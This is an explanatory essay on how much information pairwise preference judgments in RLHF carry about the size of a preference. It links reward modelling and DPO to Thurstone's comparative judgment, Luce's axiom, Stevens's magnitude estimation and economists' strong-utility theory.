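# How much information pairwise preference margins carry: what psychophysical scaling shows

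## What is a preference margin?

A preference margin is how much better one item is than another. In work on AI, the items are usually two answers that language models have written to the same prompt, and the judge is a paid annotator or a user. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these judgments and train their models on them, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training data mostly record only which answer the judge preferred, not by how much. The question of whether such choices also carry information about the margin is older than AI. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that one could work out distances between items from how often people choose one over the other.

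Researchers use the word "margin" for at least four different things: how much more a person values one answer than the other, how reliably people tell the two answers apart, how large an annotator says the difference is, and the difference between the two scores a trained model computes. These often agree but can differ.

### One comparison

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better, and it is the basic unit of data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One participant had asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next afternoon. Answer A proposed two blocks of focused work that day, a run-through in the evening and some spare time the next morning, but left the timing of the main block to the user's habits. Answer B, which the language model wrote with access to stored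 facts about the user, put the main block between noon and two because this user tended to be most productive around noon. The participant saw the answers side by side and had five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. The participant chose "A much better" and left the optional comment box empty.

Other projects use different scales. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA on a six-step scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no tie. The guidelines define "slightly better" as a minor difference or a matter of taste, "better" as clearly ahead but not by very much,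 and "much better" as a larger gap, such as when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. Three to five annotators judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most closely and rounded the result, so a pair can end up with a score of zero, meaning a tie, even though annotators could not choose that rating.

According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce each preference rating to a chosen and a rejected answer, so "much better" and "slightly better" ratings look the same in the training data.

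### From comparisons to a trained model

Basic RLHF has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

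The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. The higher-scoring option's probability rises to 73% with a difference of 1, 88% with a difference of 2, and 95% with a difference of 3. The difference in scores equals the log-odds of choosing the higher-scoring option. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 4 can be interpreted only relative to the alternative's score.

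To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the reward model's predictions are poor. For one comparison the standard loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's score is ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it is behind by 1. The formula doesn't include the size of the preference, but minimizing the loss still produces one. If 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose A, their 73 judgments push the difference in scores up and the other 27 push it down. The average loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed 73%, at a difference of 1. That difference comes from how often annotators chose A, since none of them reported the size of their preference. If all 100 choose A, no judgments push the difference down, so a larger difference always lowers the loss a little further. Where the difference ends up then depends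 on when training stops and on what the reward model has learned from other pairs.

In practice, there is rarely a frequency to match. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for any given pair of answers. The reward model's estimate for that pair therefore depends on a pattern across many similar pairs.

In the last step, developers look for a language model that maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Liu and colleagues write the penalty as τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, where the constant τ sets the penalty's strength. The exact solution multiplies the original odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r_A − r_B)/τ). When τ is 1, a difference in scores of 1 multiplies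 the odds by 2.7 and a difference of 3 multiplies them by 20. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that the finished model's behaviour depends on how much better one answer scored than the other, even though the comparisons recorded only which answer was better.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons. An answer's score is then implicit in how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the original model. The Bradley–Terry assumption and the form of the loss stay the same.

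### Why size matters

To choose between two answers to one prompt, it is enough to know which is better, without knowing by how much. But developers choose between whole models, and a change that improves a model's answers to some prompts may worsen its answers to others.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. On one, model A avoids a critical medical error that model B makes. Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two, so it wins two to one by count. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, model A is far better. They prove more generally that no algorithm that receives only binary choices can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. Two people may make the same choice on every prompt, and so produce identical data, but weigh the prompts so differently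 that the best model for one is not the best for the other.

The theorem applies to choices that follow the preference without error. Real choices are inconsistent, and may be more so when the difference is small. If so, how often each option is chosen would carry some of the missing information. The Bradley–Terry model relies on this. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it works, but for reasons separate from the theorem.

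Trade-offs between prompts seem to arise in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it was higher than at the start. A higher loss shows only that the model fits that comparison less well, which is weaker evidence than a worse answer would be. Still, the training traded a worse fit on some prompts for a better fit on others, without any data on which trade-offs were worthwhile.

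The size of a preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. A language model normally draws its answers at random from a distribution, so a choice between models is a choice between lotteries. Suppose one model always gives an adequate answer, and another gives an excellent answer half the time and a useless one otherwise. If excellent, adequate and useless answers are worth 10, 8 and 0, the gamble averages 5, so the steady model is better. If an adequate answer is worth only 3, the gamble is better, even though the ranking of the answers hasn't changed. The classical justification for comparing lotteries by their average value is the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which derives a numerical scale from a person's choices between lotteries, provided those choices meet certain consistency conditions. Lambert doubts that human feedback meets them, because preferences drift over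 time and the way an interface displays the options influences what people pick.

### Four quantities under one name

These decisions require the **value difference**, which is how much better one answer is for the person judging, on a scale where one difference of 2 is worth two differences of 1. No one observes it directly. Researchers can measure or compute the other three quantities, and each has served as evidence for the value difference.

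**Discriminability** is how reliably people tell two answers apart, measured by how often they choose the same one. It ranges from 50%, which is chance, to 100%, and depends on both the difference in value and how noisy the judgments are. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model this by dividing the value difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a noise level that varies from prompt to prompt. A difference of 1 with a noise level of 1 then gives 73%, as does a difference of 2 with a noise level of 2, so choice frequencies determine only the ratio of the difference to the noise. An unclear prompt could therefore bring choices close to 50–50 even when the answers differ a good deal in value.

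**Rated strength** is what the annotator reports, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The categories have an order, but coding them as 1, 2 and 3 does not mean that "much better" is three times as strong as "slightly better". Ratings may also reflect annotators' habits. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators from one contractor mostly gave ratings near "better" for one answer or the other, while ratings from a second contractor, which handled the prompts in languages other than English, clustered around a tie. The researchers suspect that the first contractor may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to judge more strongly. They also say that the second contractor's prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality.

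The **reward gap** is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives two answers. It depends on the model, so another model may give a different gap for the same pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compares explicit gaps, which come from a separate reward model, with implicit gaps, which are computed from a language model's own probabilities. Earlier work had recommended training on pairs with large explicit gaps or on pairs with small implicit ones. These recommendations conflict when both gaps are large. The sign of a gap can also contradict the dataset's label. In one example, the dataset listed a wrong answer as the preferred one, but the correct answer had a much higher implicit score (−3.4 against −8.9).

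A misspelled word is enough to make the four quantities differ. If two answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake, almost everyone who notices it will choose the clean version, but almost no one will care much. Whitfill and Slocum compare this pair with one in which one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Almost everyone chooses the accurate answer too. Suppose that 99 of 100 annotators agree in each case, that they rate the pairs as the guidelines of Wang and colleagues suggest, and that a reward model matches the frequencies exactly.

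| | One misspelled word | Dangerous health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Value difference | close to zero | very large |
| Discriminability | 99% | 99% |
| Rated strength | "slightly better" | "much better" |
| Reward gap | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The rating separates the two pairs, but the choices and a reward gap derived from them alone do not. An actual reward model might do better or worse, since it learns from many pairs at once and may have learned little about spelling. The example is plausible because, under the guidelines of Wang and colleagues, annotators may use a typo to decide between answers that otherwise look equal, and those who consider two answers tied should give a slight preference to the shorter one. If everyone followed that last rule, choices between tied answers of unequal length would be unanimous even though the value difference was zero.

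The central question about preference margins is when one of these quantities can stand in for another. Standard reward training uses choice frequencies as a guide to value and reward gaps as a guide to choice frequencies. Some developers also build the ratings into the loss, which treats rated strength as a guide to how large the reward gap should be. These substitutions are reasonable when a correct and complete answer competes with gibberish, because the value difference is large, the choices are nearly unanimous, the ratings are strong, and a competent reward model will assign a wide gap. They are less reliable when people agree about something trivial, or disagree about something that matters a great deal to each of them.

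## How does psychophysics turn choice frequencies into distances?

Psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on the physical world. A scale can measure an object's weight but not how heavy it feels, so an experimenter hands someone two weights, asks which is heavier, and counts the correct answers over many trials. Psychologists learned to turn such counts into distances between sensations, and later applied the same calculation to opinions and preferences, where there is no correct answer.

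### Just noticeable differences

In the early 1830s Ernst Heinrich Weber, a physiologist in Leipzig, found that the smallest difference people can detect between two weights grows in proportion to the weights. Someone who can barely tell 110 grams from 100 will need about 1,100 grams to notice a difference from 1,000.

"Barely" needs a definition, because people don't switch from never noticing a difference to always noticing it. In the 1880s, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow ran a randomised experiment with weights and concluded that no difference is too small to affect the answers. Accuracy falls gradually towards 50% as two weights get closer, so any threshold is a convention. In a two-way choice, psychologists usually set it at 75% correct, halfway between guessing and certainty, and call the difference that people detect at this rate the **just noticeable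 difference**. Weber's law doesn't depend on the choice of 75%. Thurstone stated the law more exactly in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), writing that for any chosen rate of correct answers except 0 and 100%, two stimuli that people tell apart at that rate always have the same ratio.

Gustav Fechner, also in Leipzig, used these differences in 1860 to build a scale of sensation. He assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to what a person feels, and counted them. If the ratio is 1.1, the first step up from 100 grams is at 110, the next at 121 and the one after at 133, and it takes a little over seven steps to reach 200 grams. Going from 200 to 400 grams takes the same number of steps, although it adds twice as many grams. Sensation on this scale grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

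S = K log R,

where R is the physical intensity, S is the sensation and K sets the unit.

Weber's law describes only which weights people confuse. To derive his own law, which also describes how heavy the weights feel, Fechner had to assume that all just noticeable differences feel equally large.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Fechner's method counts steps along a physical scale, and there isn't one for the quality of handwriting or of a chatbot's answer. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) uses the inconsistency of people's judgments instead. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions won't always prefer the same one, so the impression a specimen makes must vary. The closer the specimens are in quality, the more often this variation reverses their order. The frequency of reversals therefore indicates how far apart they are,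 relative to how much the impressions vary.

In the model, each look at item A produces an impression a, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. Item B produces an impression b in the same way, with mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B. The person chooses A whenever a is greater than b. The researcher sees only these choices and wants to estimate the means from them.

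The difference a − b also varies normally. Its average is μ_A − μ_B, and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions. A wins whenever the difference is above zero. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, A's share of the choices is Φ(z_AB), with

z_AB = (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

Researchers use the formula in reverse. They count the choices and look up the z for A's share: 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75%, 1 for 84%, 2 for 98%. That z is the distance between the items, in units of the noise in the comparison.

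Suppose that A is better than B by 1 in each of three cases. If both standard deviations are 1 and the impressions are uncorrelated, the denominator is √2, z is 0.71, and people choose A 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2 and the impressions are still uncorrelated, the denominator doubles and A's share falls to 64%. If both standard deviations are 1 but the correlation is 0.9, the denominator is 0.45 and A's share rises to 99%.

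Ordinary circumstances can change the noise in this way. According to Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), practice probably makes impressions less variable. With practice, an observer confuses two lights less often, even though each looks as bright as before. Training annotators might likewise raise the share of judgments favouring answer A from 64% to 76% without changing anyone's opinion of how much better A is. Mood can create a positive correlation between impressions, because a judge who feels generous will think better of both specimens, and this shared effect cancels when the judge compares them. Contrast creates a negative correlation, because a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. With unit noise, a correlation of −0.5 would lower the 76% to 72%.

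### From the full law to Case V

No one can solve the full equation for a set of items if every pair has its own correlation, because each new pair adds an unknown correlation along with one observed share. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions.

Case I applies to a single judge who compares every pair many times, and it assumes the correlation is the same for every pair. One item's value can serve as the zero point and its standard deviation as the unit. With n items, that leaves n − 1 values, n − 1 standard deviations and the correlation to estimate from n(n − 1)/2 observed shares. Five items are enough, since they give ten shares for nine unknowns.

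Case II extends this to a group in which each person judges each pair once, which is closer to how AI companies collect comparisons. The variation now includes disagreement between people as well as changes in each person's own impressions. For a single judge, Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the scale's definition, because one can stretch or compress the scale until the impressions of an item form that curve. For a group, he had to assume that the impressions were normally distributed, and he thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

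Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case IV also assumes that the standard deviations differ only a little, so that a simple sum can replace the square root. This mattered when researchers did the arithmetic by hand. Case V makes all the standard deviations equal. With that common standard deviation as the unit, the law shrinks to

μ_A − μ_B = √2 × z_AB.

A just noticeable difference is then always the same distance, √2 × 0.67, or about 0.95.

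Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that Case V requires only equal correlations, not zero correlations, which would be a strong assumption about real judgments. Equal correlations are enough because they make the denominator the same for every pair, so it can serve as the unit. However, this unit may differ between experiments. Applying the Case V formula to the three examples above would give distances of 1, 0.5 and 3.2 for the same value difference. Distances within one experiment are comparable if every pair has the same noise, but not if the noise varies from pair to pair, or from prompt to prompt as Khorasani and colleagues suppose.

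### When equal frequencies mean equal differences

Case V formalizes the older principle that differences people notice equally often are equal. Educational researchers had used that principle to build scales for grading handwriting and children's drawings. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone showed that it holds only if the items are equally ambiguous.

His example has three specimens, A, B and C, each better and harder to judge than the one before. Judges' impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as those of B. B is above A by one standard deviation of A's impressions, and C is above B by one standard deviation of B's. C is therefore one and a half times as far above B as B is above A, but judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, because the distance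 and both spreads grow by the same factor. Specimens of equal value can also win at different rates. If B and C have the same value but judges' impressions of C vary much more, B might beat a weaker specimen 90 or 95% of the time and C only 70 or 80%.

The principle gives no distance when choices are unanimous, even if the noise is equal, because the z for 100% is infinite. People always notice the difference between one gram and a kilogram, and also between one gram and a tonne, so counting their choices can't show which difference is larger. Mosteller made the same point about Case V, that researchers get only a ranking unless judges sometimes put two items in the wrong order.

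Shares close to 100% are nearly as awkward. If 99 of 100 judgments favour A, z is 2.33, and one more judgment for B would reduce it to 2.05. At 55 of 100, the same change moves z by only 0.03. Researchers therefore often discard very lopsided pairs. They can still estimate a long distance by adding up shorter ones if the set contains items in between, but a prompt with only two answers has no such items.

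### Testing whether distances add

Adding shorter distances is valid only if their sum agrees with direct comparisons. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 76% of the time. In Case V, each result corresponds to a z of 0.71, so the z for A and C should be 1.41, and A should beat C 92% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model adds log-odds instead. A share of 76% has log-odds of 1.15, and doubling that gives a predicted share of 91% for A over C.

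A researcher can then ask people to compare A with C. If A again wins only 76% of the time, the three items don't fit on one line with equal noise, because A would be no further from C than from B, even though B lies between them. People might be judging different qualities in different pairs, or one item might be more ambiguous than the others. In his 1929 essay *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone insisted that a description isn't measurement unless the distances between all pairs of items are consistent with each other, within the errors of the data. The economist Gérard Debreu later worked out more general conditions for such a scale that don't assume a particular shape for the curve.

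Thurstone designed the classic test on preferences to be severe. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he gave 239 undergraduates at the University of Chicago all 210 possible pairs of 21 nationalities and ethnic groups and asked them to underline the one in each pair that they would rather associate with. He kept the group mixed, with about 40% or more of the students' parents and grandparents born abroad, and he expected prejudice to distort the answers.

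Thurstone estimated the distance between two nationalities from how each compared with the others, rather than relying on their direct comparison. For Germans and Swedes, he took each other nationality in turn, found the z for its comparison with each of the two, and subtracted one z from the other. Under Case V, all these differences estimate the same distance. He left out comparisons in which more than 97% of respondents made the same choice, averaged the remaining sixteen differences and multiplied by √2, which put Germans and Swedes 0.35 apart. After placing all 21 nationalities on a line, he calculated the share of choices each should have received in each of the 210 pairs.

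The calculated and observed shares differed by 3.0 percentage points on average. Thurstone compared this with the students' consistency on 21 pairs that appeared twice in the forms, where the two shares differed by 1.9 points on average. The largest misfit, about 6 points, was for Jews, who made up 15% of the students and whom many of the other students disliked. Thurstone suspected that opinions about them varied more than opinions about other groups, or even had two peaks, either of which would violate Case V.

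This is a good fit for so crude a model, since 20 distances reproduced 210 shares. The fit is weaker evidence about long distances. The scale ran nearly six units, and at six units Case V predicts that only about one choice in 90,000 will favor the item lower on the scale, which 239 students were too few to check. The distance between the extremes came entirely from adding up shorter steps. Thurstone also checked the scale against the same data he had calculated it from, and had no formal test of whether a misfit of 3 points was too large.

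Mosteller published such a test in the third part of his *Remarks* (1951). The test converts each observed share and the share the model predicts into angles, so that random error is about the same size at 50% as at 90%, and then adds up the squared differences. If Case V holds, the total should follow a chi-square distribution with (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom for k items. Mosteller illustrated the test with baseball results instead of preferences, using the 1948 American League season, when each of the eight teams played every other team 22 times. Philadelphia won 18 of its games against St. Louis, while the model predicted about 14, but most results were closer to the predictions. The total was 14.78 with 21 degrees of freedom. If Case V held, chance alone would produce a worse fit 80 to 90% of the time.

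Passing this test isn't strong evidence for equal noise. Mosteller calculated an example with three items and 48 comparisons per pair. If one pair's true share were off by 12.5 percentage points, the test would reject the model only 16% of the time, compared with 5% if the model were correct. The test may also miss a single item with unusual variability if that item lies near the middle of the scale. Mosteller described the test as "very poor" at detecting departures from the normal curve, though he thought such departures mattered little to the method.

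### Luce's axiom and the logistic curve

The link function is the curve that converts a difference in scores into a choice probability. Thurstone's link is the normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived in 1959 from an assumption about choices, without assuming anything about impressions or noise.

Luce's choice axiom requires that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose people choosing among A, B and C pick them with nonzero probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. In direct comparisons, the odds of A over B must then be p_A/p_B, and the odds of B over C must be p_B/p_C. Multiplying the two gives p_A/p_C, the odds of A over C, so odds multiply along a chain and their logarithms add. If r_A is the logarithm of p_A, and so on, the log-odds of A over B are r_A − r_B, which is the Bradley–Terry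 model. In the earlier example, 76% means odds of 3.17 to 1 at each step, so the odds of A over C are 3.17 squared, or about 10 to 1, which is 91%. With all three on offer, the axiom predicts that 71% will choose A, 22% B and 7% C. The axiom is doubtful when some of the options closely resemble each other.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reviewed and extended results that connect the two approaches. A Thurstone model with independent impressions makes the same predictions for pairs as Luce's axiom if and only if the differences between impressions follow a logistic distribution. This happens when the impressions follow a double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Yellott proved that other distributions of impressions also produce logistic differences, so even unlimited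 pairwise data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly wouldn't identify the distribution of the impressions. Choices among three options would identify it, because only the double exponential then agrees with the axiom.

Yellott also derived the logistic link from a weaker assumption. Someone choosing one drink from coffee, tea and milk should presumably be just as likely to choose coffee if each drink is replaced with the same number of identical copies. Among Thurstone models in which every item's impressions have the same distribution apart from their average, only the double exponential guarantees this. This argument for the logistic link does not depend on which curve better fits a given set of pairwise choices, a comparison that usually doesn't help decide between them. The table shows how many just noticeable differences each link assigns to a given share.

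| Share choosing the better item | Normal link | Logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 3.45 | 4.18 |
| 99.9% | 4.58 | 6.29 |

The logistic and normal curves are almost interchangeable up to about 90% preference. Above that they differ more, because the logistic curve has fatter tails and allows more upsets between items that are far apart. Suppose five items are ranked and each is preferred to the next 76% of the time. The bottom item should beat the top one about 10 times in 1,000 under the logistic curve and 2 times in 1,000 under the normal one. A researcher would need hundreds of judgments of that one pair to see the difference. So for nearly unanimous pairs, the estimated distance depends heavily on a curve that the researcher chose for other reasons.

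### Stevens's objection

Both links use confusion to measure distance. In the 1950s S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, argued that this was a mistake, because how well people can tell two sensations apart reflects their ability to discriminate, not the strength of either sensation. He thought researchers should instead ask people how strong each sensation is.

His method was magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers to stimuli in proportion to how strong they seem. A light that looks twice as bright gets twice the number. The averages usually follow a power law, in which the reported magnitude is proportional to the physical intensity raised to some exponent. For the brightness of a small light in the dark, the exponent is about 0.33, so doubling the intensity makes the light look about 26% brighter. The exponent is about 1 for the length of a line and about 3.5 for electric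 shock, so doubling the current makes a shock feel roughly eleven times as strong.

The conflict with Fechner is clearest for length. The just noticeable difference for lines is roughly a constant fraction of their length, as Weber's law predicts, so there are about as many just noticeable differences between 10 and 20 centimetres as between 100 and 200. The two differences are therefore equal on Fechner's scale, but nearly everyone who looks at the lines sees the second as about ten times as large. If Stevens is right, a just noticeable difference between long lines is a larger difference in perceived length than one between short lines.

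Fechner's defenders answer that the numbers people give are also responses that need interpreting. Someone asked for ratios may feel only differences, and report equal differences as equal ratios. If sensation is the logarithm of intensity and people report it this way, the reports will follow a power law even though the sensation does not. Stevens also had people adjust, say, a sound until it seemed as strong as a light, without using numbers. The exponents from magnitude estimation predicted these matches well. But two logarithmic sensations with different constants would also produce a power law between the matched intensities, so the matches don't show which law sensation follows either.

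Thurstone assumed less than Fechner. He did not assume that sensations have magnitudes, and he had already allowed the noise to vary. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone constructed a series of stimuli in which sensation grows with the square of the intensity and the noise grows as well. Each stimulus is 10% more intense than the one before, and people tell the two apart exactly 75% of the time. Weber's law holds for this series, but Fechner's does not. The same explanation works for lines. Felt length can be proportional to real length, as Stevens found, if the noise is also proportional to length.

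We can hardly ever tell from choice frequencies which account is correct. Suppose that people correctly pick the longer of two lines 75% of the time when the lines differ by 10%. If felt length and its noise both grow in proportion to real length, people should be right 91.0% of the time for lines two such steps apart and 97.7% for lines three steps apart. If felt length grows with the logarithm of real length and the noise is constant, the figures are 91.1% and 97.8%. No experiment of the usual size could detect such small differences, even though the steps in felt length keep growing along the scale on the first account and are all equal on the second.

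The problem is worse for preferences, because no instrument can measure the quality of an answer. In *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 lecture, Thurstone advised against asking people to describe how excellent something is, because they differ so much in their use of superlatives. He was working on another kind of check at the time.

### Gifts, meals and lotteries

Comparisons between single items give the distances between them but no zero point, so they can't show whether one gift is worth twice as much as another. Thurstone's idea was to offer combinations as well. Several hundred people said which of various birthday presents they would rather receive, and whether they would prefer gifts A and B together or gift C alone. If the value of two gifts together is the sum of their separate values, these answers fix the zero. Suppose that A comes out at 3 on the scale, B at 4, and the two together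 at 5. Subtracting 2 from each gives 1, 2 and 3, and 2 is the only shift that makes the value of the pair equal the sum.

Thurstone and the psychologist Lyle Jones published the experiment in 1957. It depends on the assumption that values add, which Thurstone thought reasonable for a few different objects. Gulliksen (1955), in *Measurement of Subjective Values*, tested that assumption on food preferences by predicting how much people would like a combination of foods from how much they liked each one. A rule with diminishing returns fitted best, but not markedly better than addition or the two other rules he tried.

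In a later experiment, Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, had people choose between lotteries with four of the same birthday gifts as prizes, and calculated how much each gift was worth compared with receiving nothing. The zero point and the unit both agreed with those found from the pairs of gifts. This is the kind of evidence needed to answer Stevens's objection, because choices between lotteries depend on how much better one prize is than another, as well as on how easily people can tell them apart. But the experiment covered only four gifts, and people's judgments of different gifts may be about equally noisy, as Case V requires. There is much less reason to expect equal noise in a dataset that mixes spelling corrections with medical advice.

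## When do choices reveal the size of a difference as well as its direction?

Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model each turn choice frequencies into distances by assuming a particular curve relating the two. In the 1950s, several economists and philosophers worked out how much of the scale can be recovered without that assumption. The easiest case is a single person who judges the same pairs repeatedly and whose tastes don't change.

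### Choices without error

If a person never makes a mistake, their choices show only how they rank the answers. If they always pick answer A over B and B over C, their choices fit scores of 3, 2 and 1, but also 300, 2 and 1, or 3, 2.99 and 1. Any change to the scores that keeps their order predicts the same choices. Repeating the comparisons adds no information, because the person will choose the same way each time.

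*Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) describes an experiment in which Schmidt and Neugebauer gave 24 people the same 28 choices between lotteries on three consecutive days. The participants contradicted their earlier answers at a significant rate, even though they had the option to say they were indifferent.

Inconsistent choices can reveal the size of a difference. If someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C only 60% of the time, and errors are more common between answers of similar value, then A is further above B than B is above C. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a judge who compares sequences of actions. If the judge's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known noise level, unlimited noisy comparisons determine the rewards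 more exactly than unlimited error-free ones.

The result depends heavily on the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Choice frequencies reveal the size of a difference only if the judge's error rate depends on that size. A judge who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of the answers, will choose the better answer 90% of the time in every pair, so the frequencies again give only an order.

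### Strong utility

The **strong utility** model, a type of Fechner model, assumes such a dependence without specifying its shape. If P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b, the model requires a score u for every option such that

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, defined a utility function in a way that requires the choice probability to rise with every increase in the utility difference. The link function, which converts differences into probabilities, may otherwise have any shape. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's Case V both meet this requirement. Some weaker Fechner models also allow flat stretches, where a larger difference leaves the choice probability unchanged.

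No one can observe u, so a researcher needs to know which patterns of choice guarantee that it exists. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, proved that two conditions are enough. One is the quadruple condition, which in Ryan's notation requires that, for any four options,

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) if and only if P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

Under strong utility, if people choose A over B at least as often as C over D, they must also choose A over C at least as often as B over D. This is because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

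Choices can look orderly even when their probabilities don't depend on differences alone. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructed an example in which options have levels between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing the higher option exceeds 50% by half the difference in levels times the square of the higher level, so a given difference is easier to notice near the top. With levels of 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0 for A, B, C and D, A beats B 56% of the time and C beats D exactly as often. If only differences mattered, A would also beat C as often as B beats D, but the figures are 75% and 83%. No relabelling of the levels would remove this mismatch.

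The other condition, solvability, rules out gaps between options. If P(a, b) ≥ π ≥ P(a, c) for some probability π strictly between 0 and 1, there must be an option e with P(a, e) = π. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and C 60% of the time, A must beat some other option exactly 70% of the time. Wagers for money come close to meeting this requirement because an experimenter can vary the stakes by tiny amounts.

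Together, the conditions determine the scores except for the choice of origin and unit. To build the scale, a researcher can give option D a score of 0 and a better option, A, a score of 1. Because there are no gaps, some option M loses to A exactly as often as it beats D. Equal probabilities mean equal differences, so M's score must be 1/2. The option halfway between M and A gets 3/4, and further halving locates any option between D and A as precisely as needed. Starting with scores of 32 and 212 would give the same scale with a different origin and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The procedure doesn't use the link function, so the researcher can then find its shape by plotting the choice probabilities against the score differences.

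### Few options and an unknown curve

A prompt in a preference dataset has a handful of answers rather than a continuum, so some information about the size of differences is lost. Davidson and Marschak worked through the case of three options. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. If A is scored 1 and C is scored 0, B must lie closer to C than to A, so its score is below 1/2, but the frequencies don't narrow it further. Assuming either a logistic or a normal curve would put B at about 0.41.

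A score of 0.05 is also possible, but it would require a curve that climbs from 50% to 69% over the first twentieth of the range, reaches only 76% by 0.95 and then jumps to 88%. That curve is implausible, and assuming that the true one is reasonably smooth would exclude it. Adding more answers also narrows the range for each score, because the order of the differences between answers limits which scores are possible, and five answers have ten differences. A researcher can write out all the inequalities and check whether any scores satisfy them. This check is needed because the quadruple condition alone does not guarantee that some do, as the logician Dana Scott showed in 1964.

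With only two answers, the better one gets 1 and the worse one 0, whether the choices split 51 to 49 or 95 to 5. Estimating the size of the difference requires assuming a curve that relates it to the split.

Like Thurstone's method, strong utility fails when people always choose the same option in a pair. It would make the difference between six cents and five cents equal to the difference between thousands of dollars and nothing, which Davidson and Marschak called "intuitively absurd". They therefore required every choice probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, and did not settle how to extend the theory to choices people always make the same way.

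### Does the scale measure intensity?

Even if a person's choices meet both of Debreu's conditions perfectly, the scale might measure how much more the person likes A than B, or it might only summarize how often the person chooses each.

Many economists would have said that choices can't show strength of preference. By the early twentieth century, they had found that rankings alone were enough to derive the theory of consumer demand, and this grew into the doctrine of ordinalism. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) breaks the doctrine into three claims: utility numbers merely represent preferences, preferences merely rank options, and choices merely reveal the ranking. When Oskar Lange suggested in 1934 that people can also compare one improvement with another, R. G. D. Allen replied that this "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". Allen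 thought the only evidence could come from introspection or from asking people.

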